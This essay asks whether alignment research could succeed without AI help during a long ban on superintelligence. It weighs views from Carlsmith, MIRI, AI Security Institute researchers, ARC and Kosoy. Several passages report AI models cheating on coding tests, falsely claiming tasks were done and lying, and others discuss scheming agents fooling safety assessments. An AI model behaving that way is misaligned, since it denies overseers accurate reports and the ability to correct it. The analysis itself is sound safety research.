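So far, the way people at the companies value AI labour suggests that it mainly makes the work faster. Leike mentions an informal poll from around November 2025, in which managers of alignment research were willing to give up 10–25% of their staff to keep their AI assistants and coding tools. They would presumably give up more for today's tools, but they were still trading AI against people. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives a more dramatic example from ordinary engineering. In April 2026, Claude made over 800 fixes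 that cut one class of software errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer overseeing the work estimated that it would have taken a human four years, which is slow but not impossible.

The best argument for treating labour as a strict requirement is that alignment might need an enormous amount of it. Suppose alignment takes a million researcher-years, again an invented figure. A thousand researchers would need a thousand years, and no treaty is likely to last that long. An automated workforce of 100,000 copies, each working ten times as fast as a person, could do it in one year. For anyone planning a ban, speed-up dependence would then be practically the same as strict dependence. But a government serious about ending the ban could also train more researchers. With 50,000 of them, the work would take 20 years. This assumes the work divides neatly among people, which research often does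 not, though the same problem would slow down the AI workforce.

The companies want AI labour mostly so that alignment research can keep up with AI development. Carlsmith's worst scenarios begin when AI systems start to speed up AI development enormously. He expects human researchers to run out of time if making those systems safe still depends on them. Anthropic introduces its experiment with automated researchers by asking how alignment can keep pace with ever faster improvements in AI. Altman and Pachocki expect AI research done by AI to determine how fast the field progresses within a few years, and Leike warns that there may be little time to align superintelligence once that happens.

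An effective ban would remove this pressure. If nobody is using AI to build more capable AI, human researchers have enough time even if finding a method takes them 40 years. Carlsmith largely accepts this, writing in another footnote that with "extreme amounts of capability restraint" it would probably make sense to go as far as possible with the labour people trust most, which for a while would plausibly be human. He recommends automation mainly because he doubts the world will manage so much restraint. But he thinks that even with plenty of time, researchers might sensibly aim to build an alignment MVP before a superintelligence, because the MVP would be easier to build and would help so much.

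Anthropic also treats time as valuable in itself. Scientific American reported that in June 2026 the company publicly said it would be good to have the option of slowing or pausing AI development so that alignment research could keep up. Constellation Research's *My internal monologue reading Anthropic's big idea posts* quotes a longer passage in which Anthropic says it expects it would pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. The pause would be temporary and would apply to developing new systems, so researchers could presumably keep using Claude. Anthropic's position is therefore weak evidence about what humans could do with no AI at all, but researchers would also have frozen models under the MIRI draft.

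### AI as a judge of other AI

OpenAI originally wanted AI help more for judgement than for labour, since developers align today's models partly by rating their answers and training them on the ratings. Leike describes current alignment as "on easy mode" because researchers can still read and understand what models do. Once they can't, he expects the work to feel like improving a score on a test that nobody can look at or fully trust.

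The proposed remedy is scalable oversight, in which AI systems help people evaluate other AI systems. In one version, two AIs argue for opposite answers and a human judges the debate. In another, people and AIs split a difficult judgement into parts that are easier to check.

Here the case for strict dependence is stronger, because adding judges does not make up for a lack of understanding. Carlsmith imagines a giant team of average online gig workers assessing new string theory research. He doubts that they would succeed even if they could divide up the task and listen to AIs debate it. Physicists might be in the same position when assessing a superhuman AI's string theory. The gig workers could at least study physics for ten years, but more study would not help the physicists if the AI's reasoning is beyond any human mind.

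This argument is about judging a superhuman system's work, but no such system would exist during a ban. Researchers would be judging alignment research written by other humans. As Carlsmith observes, anyone who thinks the human-only path could work already assumes that people would recognise a solution. Developers would need AI judges later, when they trained a superhuman system, but governments could lift the ban based on a method that included these judges before anyone had built them.

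No one has yet tested AI judges on systems well beyond human ability, and experts might refuse to endorse a plan that relied on such judges until they had seen them cope. There are some substitutes for that test. In December 2023, the Superalignment team published experiments in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one. Carlsmith suggests keeping recent string-theory results out of an AI's training data, then seeing whether physicists from other specialities can use the AI to reproduce them. Such work could continue for decades on models of permitted size. It would show how well oversight works across today's gaps in ability, but researchers would have to extrapolate to larger gaps. Whether they could do so confidently depends on how much they can learn about superhuman AI without having one to examine.

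### AI as the thing under study

Some alignment failures may appear only in AI systems more capable than those researchers have. If so, researchers could not observe these failures yet, however much time and staff they had, just as medical researchers cannot observe a disease that nobody has caught.

This has already happened on a small scale. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company gave some staff access to a model trained to work on long tasks. The model failed in new ways that existing tests had missed, so OpenAI suspended access and used the failures to build new tests and improve its monitoring. Leike describes a similar case from 2025. Models that had gone through a lot of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) were cheating on programming tests and lying, and he was nervous enough to write an internal memo about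 it. Later models from Anthropic behaved much better after fairly simple changes to their training. Researchers found both the problem and the remedy by working with the new models.

The dependence might be strict, because more time and more people cannot supply this kind of observation. If superhuman systems fail in a way that no weaker system does, human researchers could study frozen models for a century without seeing that failure. Carlsmith agrees that new capabilities can bring new problems, and that research on weaker AI is then not enough. He answers that researchers could study the superintelligence itself, provided it had no immediate opportunity to take over, but a ban on building one would rule this out.

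However, scientists often make reliable predictions about things they have not observed. Carlsmith says he can be quite confident that his acquaintance Bob will not stab him with a butcher's knife, even if he has never handed Bob one. Before any model was capable enough to test the idea, theorists were also discussing AI that deceives its trainers. Under a ban, researchers could look for more such possibilities in advance, and could deliberately build faults into permitted models to see whether their methods found them. They would also have far longer to understand each model than they do now, when a new one arrives every few months. OpenAI may have been surprised partly because no one had much time to study the previous generation.

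Researchers could therefore probably learn much more from existing systems than they have so far, but theory has limits. People described the danger of deception early on, yet they had to wait for more capable models to find out how often it occurred and what reduced it. They might face the same uncertainty about more serious failures in a superhuman system. How much that matters depends on what evidence a government requires to lift the ban. Researchers might eventually produce a strong theory supported by decades of experiments on weaker systems, but they could not show the method working on a superhuman system while the ban lasted.

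Of the ways research may depend on AI, this one is the most likely to remain after a long halt. Given enough time, human labour can replace AI labour unless some step is beyond human intelligence, and developers do not need AI judges until they have something superhuman to judge. But however long researchers wait, they cannot get evidence about a system that nobody may build. This differs slightly from premise 2, because the AI would only have to exist so that people could examine it, and would not have to contribute ideas to the research. The circularity argument still works with the premise changed in this way, and it comes closer to Dean Ball's complaint that researchers must build large parts of a superintelligence to find out whether it is safe. The people drafting a ban would then only have to let somebody build a few stronger systems for study under guard, which is a much smaller exception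 than allowing companies to hand over alignment research to AI.

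## The case that AI help would not yield a solution anyone could trust

An exception to the ban that let AI do alignment research would be worthwhile only if people could trust the results. Some critics of automated alignment research doubt that they could. In their view, a ban without this exception would lose little, because AI could not have shown that a superintelligence was safe.

### A second circle, inside the plan

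MIRI's *The Problem* (2025), an essay on the danger of superintelligence, calls plans to align it using unaligned AIs "unsound". To finish a long project despite unexpected events, a system has to keep changing its plans while still heading for the same distant result, and MIRI regards this as essentially the same thing as pursuing a goal. The chess program Stockfish does this on a small scale when it finds a new attack after an opponent blocks the first. But developers cannot yet choose which goal a system acquires in training. They are more likely to get a rough substitute for the one they wanted, much as evolution gave humans a taste for sweet and fatty food instead of a concern for nutrition. An AI able to finish a project as hard as aligning superintelligence would then probably have the wrong goal, and correcting the AI would interfere with that goal.

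An AI that is too weak to be dangerous, whatever its goals, may also be too weak to solve alignment. One capable of solving it would be safe only if someone had already aligned it.

The plan to automate alignment research may therefore be circular too. A is the date researchers align the AI that is supposed to help them. As before, H is the date it helps and S is the date researchers solve alignment, so the plan requires A < H < S. That order is possible if aligning a research assistant is easier than aligning a superintelligence. But if both require the same breakthrough, A and S are the same date, and the plan would require S to come before itself.

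A legislature can break the ban's circle with an exception or a repeal, because that circle consists of rules. If the plan's circle exists, it follows from facts about AI and would remain without a ban, so lifting a ban early would release powerful AI without providing any help that people could trust. Anyone who accepts this circle and believes in strict dependence has to conclude that nobody will ever align a superintelligence. MIRI avoids that conclusion by rejecting strict dependence. According to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, nothing in principle prevents humans from building an aligned superintelligence, although they would need a much better understanding of what they were doing and different tools from today's.

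Carlsmith denies that both jobs need the same breakthrough. The assistant only has to match top human experts, and it may not need the long-term goals that worry MIRI. Alignment research as a whole has a distant aim, but a single AI could work on limited tasks with near-term targets and without knowing much about its own situation. In April 2025, he thought it quite unlikely that existing models were scheming, and plausible that the first AIs that are good at research would resemble them. If they did scheme, developers might still detect and prevent it. He treats getting useful work out of AIs that are actively scheming as a frightening last resort.

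Even if an assistant of the right strength would be safe, developers might accidentally build a stronger one. MIRI points out that AI took about a year to go from never beating the weakest human professionals at Go to never losing to the strongest. A company racing its rivals could pass the level of a useful assistant just as fast. A treaty that limits the size of each training run would reduce this danger.

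*Alignment bootstrapping is dangerous* makes the simpler objection that companies expecting AI to solve alignment are admitting they cannot solve it themselves, and so are applying an untried technique to a problem of unknown difficulty. Carlsmith has heard a version of this complaint, that people want AI to do their "alignment homework", and notes that hardly anyone objects to AI doing coding or cancer research. His comparison answers the charge of shirking, but the technique is still untried.

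### How a convincing safety assessment could be wrong

Bowkis and colleagues, who work at the UK government's AI Security Institute, argue that the plan could end in catastrophe even if the AIs doing the research are not scheming. They worry about research that looks finished and survives extensive human review but is wrong. They set aside the possibility that the research simply fails, because people would then know that they had no solution.

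In the imagined scenario, each AI agent works with human researchers to align a more capable successor. Together they produce an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the successor is not scheming. If that probability is high enough, developers deploy the successor, which then helps to assess the agent after it. Each assessment must therefore also determine whether people will be able to judge the successor's own research well enough to produce the next assessment.

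Some of the research has clear right answers. Experts can check a proof or test a piece of code. Other tasks are what Bowkis and colleagues call fuzzy, with no clear criteria for success. People can do some fuzzy tasks reliably, such as recognising a bus in a photograph, even if they can't say exactly how they do it. The dangerous tasks are fuzzy ones on which human judgement is systematically wrong. Many 19th-century physicists, for example, believed without good evidence in the luminiferous aether, a medium that was supposed to carry light. They abandoned the idea only after Michelson and Morley's experiments of 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905.

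Physics recovered because researchers kept testing its ideas. Alignment researchers cannot safely run the most relevant test, which is to give a powerful AI the chance to do serious harm and see what it does. They have to rely on substitutes, such as honesty tests, models with faults built in on purpose, and probes of a model's internal workings. Someone then has to judge how much these substitutes reveal about the system developers want to deploy. If that judgement is too optimistic, a misaligned system may be in use before anyone finds the mistake.

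Human researchers make such misjudgements too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect AI's to be harder to catch. Developers train AI to produce work that human judges approve of, so the remaining errors will tend to be those the judges miss. AI also makes mistakes that a person would not. A research agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal to the model under study that it is being tested. Models can also recognise who wrote a text from subtle clues, so the same information could leak in ways that no reviewer would think to check. Later agents might offer arguments that rest on concepts no human can follow. And because AI produces research so quickly, reviewers would feel pressure to hurry.

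Current models already make plenty of errors, although many are fairly easy to spot. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time when Anthropic gave it impossible coding tasks. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have completed an impossible coding task in 29% of samples. Neither behaviour counts as scheming under Bowkis and colleagues' definition, which requires an AI to pursue a hidden objective strategically.

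The risk grows as people delegate more. At first, humans would choose the goals, interpret the results and assemble the safety assessment, while agents ran experiments and searched for misbehaviour. Later, agents would also propose research programmes and new ways to measure alignment, and humans would act more like a funding body reviewing the results of its grants. If an agent designed a flawed measure, every study that used it to judge success would inherit the flaw.

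### Ten papers that share one assumption

A safety assessment can be badly wrong even if each paper behind it is right about its own uncertainty. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of ten papers that all suggest a new agent is not scheming, but that all assume the same theory of how agents behave. Some invented numbers show how much this could matter:

- Before reading the papers, the assessors think the agent is as likely to be scheming as not.
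- An agent that is not scheming passes every study.
- If the shared theory is right, a scheming agent has a 50% chance of passing each study, independently of the others. If the theory is wrong, the studies cannot detect scheming, so it passes them all.
- There is a 10% chance that the theory is wrong.

A scheming agent would then pass any one study with probability 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.55. Suppose each paper reports this figure correctly, and the agent passes all ten studies.

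Assessors who treat the papers as independent will calculate that a scheming agent had a 0.55^10 ≈ 0.0025 chance of passing all ten, and will put the probability that the agent is scheming at 0.0025 / (1 + 0.0025), or about 0.25%. But a scheming agent's real chance of passing all ten is 0.9 × 0.5^10 + 0.1 ≈ 0.101, so the correct probability is 0.101 / 1.101, or about 9.2%, which is 36 times as high.

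More papers of the same kind would hardly help. After a hundred, the mistaken calculation would give a risk of practically zero, but the correct figure would still be about 9.1%, because almost all the remaining risk comes from the theory being wrong. A single study that reduced the chance of the theory being wrong from 10% to 1% would help far more, bringing the probability of scheming down to about 1.1% even with only the original ten papers.

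Copies of a single AI model have the same training data and weights, so they are likely to share more assumptions and biases than human researchers and reviewers do. A workforce of 100,000 copies might therefore produce much less independent evidence than its size suggests.

In practice, nobody would have a neat list of shared assumptions. Bowkis and colleagues warn that papers can be connected as a group even when no two of them are connected. New connections can also appear suddenly. If an agent learned to influence its own training, every paper that had assumed it couldn't would fail at the same time. Developers could make the evidence easier to combine by asking an agent to pick out a few key papers, but they would then have to trust the agent's choice.

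### Training AI to do work that people cannot easily check

Bowkis and colleagues say that developers must train agents to do hard-to-supervise work reliably the first time. They discuss two ways to attempt this, and do not conclude that automating alignment research is hopeless.

One approach is to train agents on related tasks that people can check, and hope that the skill carries over. For example, an agent might learn to predict the results of existing honesty tests before being asked to design a better one. But if the existing tests are poor measures of honesty, the training may not work. People also can't directly confirm that the skill has carried over unless they can judge the harder task. Some people expect good judgement to emerge anyway as AI trains on a wider range of tasks, and AI's skill at writing might seem to support them. Bowkis and colleagues reply that people can tell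 whether writing is good, so developers can train for it with human feedback.

The other way is to use scalable oversight to split a difficult judgement into easier ones. Some of the smaller questions would still be hard, such as how relevant an experiment on a deliberately faulty model is to the agent that developers want to deploy. The answers would also be uncertain and connected to one another, like the ten papers above, and existing methods offer no good way to combine them. A debate between two AIs, for instance, is designed to break a claim into deductive steps, whereas a safety assessment has to combine probabilities.

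Bowkis and colleagues propose experiments on both approaches, most of which use questions that someone can already answer. One team could tell an agent to hide errors in a collection of papers, and another team could use AI to try to find them. Non-specialists could work with agents to try to reproduce results that the AI has never seen, as in Carlsmith's string-theory test, to learn which ways of dividing the work succeed. An agent could also condense a large body of research into a few new studies, and developers could score it by how well a second agent predicted the original conclusions from those studies alone. Human reviewers would then have less to read and fewer hidden connections to worry about.

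*Preparing for Automated Alignment* describes a similar proposal, a blind test of whether safety researchers notice flaws in AI outputs. Researchers who missed simple flaws would be unlikely to catch subtle ones. Its author now thinks most of this research agenda does not work in its current form, although a similar approach might.

Frozen models would probably be enough for much of this work, so a ban need not stop it.

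### Why capabilities research is easier to automate

Developers who want a more capable AI can train a model, test it on a benchmark, adjust the training and repeat. They can measure most of what they want directly, while alignment researchers have to rely on substitute measures. AI may therefore become good at making AI more capable before it becomes good at making AI safe. A reader commenting on Carlsmith's essay argues that no amount of effort to automate alignment research could fully remove this disadvantage, and concludes that society needs norms or laws to slow capabilities research.

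Carlsmith agrees that capabilities research benefits from having so many metrics to improve, but he takes some comfort that capabilities research has evaluation problems too. For example, an AI that helps to plan a more capable system might flatter its developers' mistaken ideas and so cause the project to fail. Companies have strong reasons to fix such problems, and the remedies might also work for alignment research. The same applies to biology and other sciences that companies want to automate. But he adds that a company can repeat a failed training run, whereas a flawed safety case might leave no opportunity to try again. Companies might also automate AI development long before they turn to biology, so remedies from other sciences could arrive too late.

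The difference in difficulty supports a ban more than it supports the view that AI help is useless. It matters most when the two kinds of research compete, and an effective ban would end that competition. But the difference also makes exceptions to a ban riskier, because an official who approves an AI to do alignment research may be approving a system that is even better at the research the ban forbids.

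### Starting with the research that people can check

Carlsmith's main answer to the evaluation problem is to first automate the alignment research that people can check, and then use a huge amount of it to find better ways of checking conceptual research. People are fairly good at judging work that they can test by experiment or check with formal methods such as mathematics, including theories as original as Einstein's, because these make testable predictions. They are much worse at judging conceptual work, and Carlsmith assumes that building a safe superintelligence will require a good deal of it.

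For instance, researchers could write subtly bad philosophical arguments, find readers who miss the flaws, and see what kinds of AI assistance help those readers spot them. They could train an AI on easy physics problems and test it on harder ones they can still check, to learn how it might perform on problems they can't. They could build a simulated civilisation, ask AIs to forecast its future, and run the simulation to see which forecasts were right. Carlsmith thinks alignment is unusually well suited to experiments, because researchers can examine a model's internal workings and repeat tests at computer speed.

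The two kinds of research are hard to separate, though. Bowkis and colleagues point out that even a seemingly routine experiment, such as using AI to search for misbehaviour in a model, requires someone to decide which behaviour to look for, how to set up the test and how to interpret the results. Carlsmith himself says a safety case is partly conceptual, because it has to combine many kinds of evidence.

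His plan is therefore more convincing for errors within individual studies than for errors in combining them. In the example of the ten papers, automated experiments could reduce the risk considerably if the shared theory made predictions about existing models, but they would be much less useful if the theory could fail only in systems nobody had yet built. The proposed tests of checking methods also rely mostly on questions whose answers somebody knows or can find out. Researchers would still have to judge whether a method that works on those questions also works when nobody knows the answer.

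### Human research needs checking too

Research done without AI still has to be judged. If people could recognise a solution that human researchers had found, as the human-only path assumes, they might also recognise one that an AI had found. Carlsmith makes this point but adds that people usually have good reason to think their colleagues are trying to do honest work, and may not have such evidence about an AI. For example, a manager's review might catch an employee's accidental bugs but miss bugs the employee had hidden on purpose.

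Human alignment research is already hard to judge. Carlsmith quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, who said that people had spent ten years arguing about whether to believe him or Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, although both were honest. Yudkowsky meant that the claims of AIs that might be lying would be even harder to judge. But if experts cannot settle a disagreement between two honest humans, they may also struggle to agree that superintelligence is safe, and the Future of Life Institute's statement requires that agreement before a ban ends.

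MIRI also doubts that even a well-funded crash programme could identify the right solutions, because too few experts can tell which proposals would be lethal. The organisers would have to find those experts among many people with strong incentives to oversell their own ideas. The experts would also need the authority to reject bad proposals, even if that meant rejecting every proposal at first. MIRI can easily imagine the work taking several generations of researchers.

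A long ban would at least give human researchers time to find one another's mistakes, without large numbers of AI-written papers to review or pressure to approve the next system. But they would have to rely on the same kinds of substitutes and would have the same difficulty combining correlated evidence. The evaluation problem is therefore a reason to trust AI research less than human research, but it also makes a ban's exit condition harder for human researchers to meet.

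The objection is also stronger against handing over the research than against using AI for labour. As long as humans choose the questions and interpret the results, an AI that writes code and runs experiments can save them years of work, and they can check much of what it does. A ban that excluded AI researchers would therefore lose a lot unless frozen models could already do most of this work or human researchers had enough time to do it themselves.

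## The case for human researchers with decades of time

A long ban would give human researchers time that they would otherwise probably run out of. If they could solve alignment in a few decades without using AI systems as researchers, then solving it would not strictly require AI, and the ban would end as intended, though late.

The book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* claims only that nothing in principle prevents human researchers from solving alignment. A reader replying to MIRI (2024), which announced that MIRI would prioritize policy over research, goes much further. The reader thinks people may solve the technical problem within ten years, perhaps much sooner, and sees no proof that this is beyond people of ordinary intelligence. The reader estimates that only 10 to 20 people have ever developed an original approach, and that many of them share background assumptions. If so, their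 lack of success is weak evidence about what a larger and more varied group could do.

The reader compares them to the physicists who believed in the aether. Lorentz and Poincaré had many of the key ideas of special relativity but never took the final step, because they held on to the traditional concepts of space and time. If alignment needs a similar change of concepts, it could look hopeless until shortly before someone solves it. That is a good reason not to read much into the field's current pessimism. But people tell the story of relativity because Einstein succeeded, and it doesn't show how many other problems looked hopeless and stayed that way.

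Paul Christiano, who returned in 2026 to run the Alignment Research Center (ARC), gives a different reason to think that researchers can work ahead of the technology. In 2016 he published his best guess about what powerful AI would look like. In *Returning to ARC* he judges it a good description of the AI of 2026, although transformers, the design behind today's language models, did not yet exist. He expects AI to change even less between now and the arrival of broadly superhuman AI. He thinks a model that tried to take over a government would be doing nothing conceptually new compared with one that hacks a website to earn a reward in training. He would not bet on researchers finding better methods by watching the current ones fail.

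If he is right, researchers have less need to wait for stronger systems to study. But he is judging the accuracy of his own forecast, and a system's general design is easier to foresee than the specific ways it will fail.

### Research that a ban would leave alone

Mathematician Vanessa Kosoy wants a general mathematical theory of agents, meaning systems that learn about the world and make long-term plans to reach their goals. Work of this kind is known as agent foundations. With such a theory, researchers could prove that an AI design is aligned as long as certain assumptions hold. Kosoy compares this to computer security, where a proof that a system is secure won't protect someone who uses their birthday as a password. The proof still helps, because people then only have to argue about the assumptions.

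Kosoy's *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023) starts from AIXI, Marcus Hutter's model of a perfect agent. AIXI treats every possible computer program as a hypothesis about how its world works, gives more weight to simpler ones, and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. No computer could run AIXI, and it would be unsafe even if one could. The agenda is largely a list of AIXI's other defects and ways to fix them.

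One defect concerns mistakes that an agent cannot undo. Suppose that in one possible world button A leads to a permanently good outcome and button B to a permanently bad one, and that in another world the outcomes are swapped. An agent can find out which world it is in only by pressing a button, and if it presses the wrong one, it cannot recover. No theory can guarantee that an agent will learn to act well in both worlds, so researchers need a different kind of guarantee.

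Another defect is that a real agent is far smaller than the world around it, so none of its hypotheses can describe that world completely. Kosoy's answer is infra-Bayesianism, a theory of how to learn and decide when the truth is not among the possibilities an agent can consider. According to *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, this matters for agents that modify themselves or deal with other agents.

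The agenda has produced peer-reviewed mathematics. The *Proceedings of Thirty Eighth Conference on Learning Theory* include a paper by Alexander Appel and Kosoy on regret bounds, which limit how much worse a learner does than one that follows the best strategy from the start. The Conference on Learning Theory's *Conference Program* for 2026 lists another paper by Kosoy. In 2023 she was fairly optimistic that the agenda would lead to a solution and had met no obstacle that cast doubt on the whole project, but she said most of the work was still to come. Nobody has a good mathematical theory of why deep learning, the method behind modern AI, works as well as it does. Until someone finds one, her results do not directly apply to the systems companies build.

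None of this requires frontier AI. As Kosoy told Petillo in *Interview with Vanessa Kosoy*, algorithms are mathematical objects, so researchers can study them without waiting for new data. She thinks the field lacks theorists, and that theory is the best use of any time a policy of delay might provide.

ARC works on the kind of networks that companies use. To find out how many of a thousand mathematics problems a language model can solve, researchers have to run it and count, because nobody can predict the score by analysing how the model works. ARC wants to make this sort of prediction for dangerous behaviour. Suppose a model would try to seize control on one input in a billion. A developer who tested it on a million random inputs would have a 99.9% chance of seeing nothing wrong. ARC hopes to estimate how often the model would do this by analysing the network, then train the model until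 the estimate is acceptably low.

A single artificial neuron shows the difference between testing and this kind of analysis. A common type of neuron outputs its input if the input is positive, and zero otherwise. If the inputs follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, someone could estimate the average output by trying thousands of inputs, or calculate it exactly as 1/√(2π), which is about 0.4. ARC does something similar to this calculation for whole networks, using the statistics of one layer to work out those of the next. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) describes a way to do this for simple networks with random weights, provided they are wide enough.

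Trained networks are much harder, because training gives their weights structure that random weights lack. According to the same paper, researchers will probably need access to the training process to identify that structure. Christiano says ARC cannot yet explain even the simplest trained networks. In an overview written for ARC, one of its researchers admits that they do not fully understand any non-trivial example of learned structure. ARC has also spent very little time lately deciding what behaviour it would train a model towards.

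David Matolcsi also argues in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* that no method could explain everything a large model does, so any method has to be selective. One that concentrates on whatever makes the model perform well might miss scheming, which may contribute nothing to performance. Someone at ARC later replied that the organisation had much clearer answers to most such questions in 2026, though not necessarily more comforting ones.

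Christiano puts ARC's chance of achieving its most ambitious goals at about 10% before superhuman AI makes its researchers obsolete. A ban would remove that deadline, but more time might not raise the figure by much. ARC's approach assumes that finding an explanation for a network's behaviour is not much harder than training the network, which Christiano thinks is less likely than not. If the assumption is wrong, researchers might be unable to explain large models however many years they have. He thinks there is a good chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months whether it is right.

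Most of ARC's current work is mathematics and experiments on small networks, which even the MIRI draft would allow. Later stages might be more difficult, because ARC wants to record structure as it forms during training. A frozen model has already been trained, so researchers would have to rely on whatever records its developer kept. ARC is also a poor example of research without AI, because its staff already use AI extensively and it is hiring someone to automate as much of their work as possible.

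Interpretability, the study of what happens inside trained models, is by far the largest of these programmes. Of the roughly 2,300 safety papers that three leading machine-learning conferences accepted between 2019 and mid-2026, 657 were on interpretability and only 27 on agent foundations, according to a count that relied on an AI to classify them. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that existing models show enough unexplained behaviour to keep researchers busy for decades. For example, nobody knows exactly what was going on inside Microsoft's Bing chatbot when it threatened users.

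Frozen models would be enough for interpretability research, but understanding them might not produce a way to align a superintelligence. In their book, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares call the whole current approach to AI a dead end for alignment. If they are right, interpretability could explain why today's methods fail, but someone would still have to invent better ones.

### How much work people could do

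About 600 people worked full-time on technical AI safety in 2025, according to a count of staff at 68 active organisations. The true number is probably higher, because the count misses many academics and Chinese research groups. If the field stayed at 600 people for 30 years, it would supply 18,000 researcher-years. If it grew by 10% a year, it would supply about 98,700 and employ around 9,500 people by the end. The field grew faster than that from 2010 to 2025, averaging about 21% a year.

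A thousand copies of an AI researcher working at ten times human speed would do 10,000 researcher-years of work each year, if their work were as good as a person's. They would match the smaller human total in less than two years and the larger one in less than ten.

The condition about quality may not hold. *Some thoughts on automating alignment research* assumes that 100 tokens (the word fragments a language model produces) could be worth one second of a researcher's time, but that number is more or less made up. The rate would also differ from task to task. Anthropic chose to test its automated researchers on alignment failures that public benchmarks can measure, and no such benchmark exists for a new theory of agency. Running a thousand copies of an AI will not solve a problem that needs an idea the AI cannot have.

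Some research also has to happen in order. Suppose alignment takes 15 steps, each of which depends on the one before and takes a good team two years. Humans would need 30 years, whether the field had 600 people or 60,000. AI working ten times as fast would need three years, however many copies were running. Its tenfold advantage compares with about 17-fold if the work could be divided perfectly among 600 people. Any step that required a long experiment would narrow the gap further.

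For the same reason, the larger human total is less impressive than it looks. Almost two thirds of the 98,700 researcher-years would come in the last ten years, too late to shorten the early steps. Kosoy doesn't think this would hold back her agenda much, since she says it has many problems that people could start on in parallel. ARC also wants to give parts of its work to academics, who could each extend its methods to the kind of system they know best.

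Copies of one AI are likely to share blind spots, but so are people who learned the subject from the same few writers. Human researchers have an advantage here only if the field recruits people who think differently. A ban lasting decades would at least give new generations time to bring in other ideas.

Very few of the 600 work on the more fundamental programmes. Shallow Review's *Heuristic explanations* estimates that between one and ten people work full-time on ARC's kind of research. Kosoy's group has two members and at that size would supply only 60 researcher-years in three decades. The headline totals are therefore a better guide to how much talent is available than to how much of it would go to the hardest problems.

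Nobody knows how many researcher-years alignment requires, and informed guesses about its difficulty vary widely. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that some researchers now think most of the work is done. In January 2026 David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even if alignment research makes no further progress. The reader who replied to MIRI thought ten years might be enough, while MIRI can imagine the work taking several generations. None of these estimates is based on a list of tasks and the time each would take, so a 30-year ban might be much longer than necessary or much too short.

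### Why MIRI turned from research to policy

MIRI has more experience of human-only alignment research than anyone else. It was founded in 2000 to build smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, because its founders assumed that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Yudkowsky decided this was wrong, and around 2003 MIRI turned to alignment. It concentrated on agent foundations from 2013 and began a more engineering-heavy programme in 2017. By the end of 2020 Soares had concluded that the newer programme had "largely failed".

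In January 2024 MIRI announced that policy and public communication would probably take priority over research. It said that people understood far too little about how to align smarter-than-human systems, and that most of the field was working on side issues or assuming the hard parts away. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had also impressed some of its staff more than they expected, suggesting that less time remained. Politicians and the public had taken the danger more seriously than MIRI had expected. By December MIRI was saying that alignment research had gone "far too slowly to prevent disaster".

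These two decades are evidence that the problem is hard, but they barely tested whether human researchers could solve it. Even if MIRI had employed ten researchers throughout, they would have done about 200 researcher-years of work, which today's field does in four months. Much of MIRI's pessimism was also about how little time was left. When MIRI polled most of its researchers in autumn 2023, their median estimate was that human-level AI was nine years away. MIRI hoped that governments would halt AI development for long enough "for the world to find some realistic path forward", as its newsletter put it.

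Soares and Yudkowsky, two of the best-known advocates of a long ban, do not expect alignment research by ordinary people to end it. According to a footnote to MIRI's January announcement, they think humanity should not attempt alignment at its current level of cognitive ability and should enhance researchers first. Others at MIRI had different levels of hope. Lisa Thiergart, for instance, dissented from the change of priorities because she thought research was what MIRI did best.

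### Agreeing on a wrong answer

More time helps only if researchers can tell when they have succeeded. MIRI concedes that regulators might struggle to recognise when it had become safe to continue. If Anyone Builds It's *How long would it take to solve the ASI alignment problem?* warns that the problem is hard because mistakes are lethal as well as because time is short, and gives an example from astronomy. By the year 500, scholars had agreed that the Sun went around the Earth. A thousand years later, scholars largely rejected Copernicus's alternative, and they changed their minds only after Galileo used a telescope to see moons orbiting Jupiter.

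The medieval view of the solar system would have met an exit condition that requires scientific consensus, like the one in the Future of Life Institute's statement. Astronomers eventually corrected that view through observation, and nobody died because of the mistake. Alignment researchers can't count on observation to correct their mistakes, or on those mistakes being harmless.

The comparison with early astronomers is too harsh on alignment researchers. Early astronomers had no telescopes and no large community of rivals looking for errors, while a modern field can run thousands of experiments on AI models and pay people to look for flaws in its leading theories. The astronomers' long mistake shows that time alone doesn't correct a consensus, but we can't infer from it how long a well-organised field would stay wrong.

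The theoretical programmes could supply part of the missing test. If Kosoy succeeded, other mathematicians could check her proofs, leaving only the question of whether her assumptions held in the real world. If ARC succeeded, sceptics could compare its predictions with the behaviour of networks they had trained themselves. Either result would be better evidence than experts' general feeling that the problem was under control, but both would still require judging a system that nobody had built.

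### Whether the field would keep growing

The totals above hold only if someone keeps paying for the research. AI companies employ some of the field's researchers because the companies are building more capable systems and need to make them safe. A halt would weaken that motive. Philanthropists and governments might also turn to problems that seemed more urgent. Some of the work that would matter most is already short of money. Kosoy, in *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, says her group spent about $400,000 in a year. She tried to raise money on the crowdfunding site Manifund to hire a third researcher and received nothing.

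A ban could also enlarge the field of alignment research. The world may have about 100,000 machine-learning researchers, and many of them would need other work. If only 2% moved to alignment, the field would more than quadruple. AI companies might still be able to afford these researchers since, according to Reed, the alignment researcher Geoffrey Irving thinks society could spend years learning to use existing models even if training of new ones stopped.

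If the field shrank by 5% a year, it would supply about 9,400 researcher-years over 30 years. The total would never reach 12,000, however long the ban lasted, because each year would add 5% less than the one before. If alignment took 15,000 researcher-years, people would never solve it, even though they were capable of doing so. The ban would then prevent its own lifting even though strict dependence was false.

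A government could prevent this quite cheaply. Kosoy's group spends about $200,000 per person. At that rate, the field that grows by 10% a year would cost about $20 billion over three decades, not counting inflation or computing power.

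## The case for making researchers smarter first

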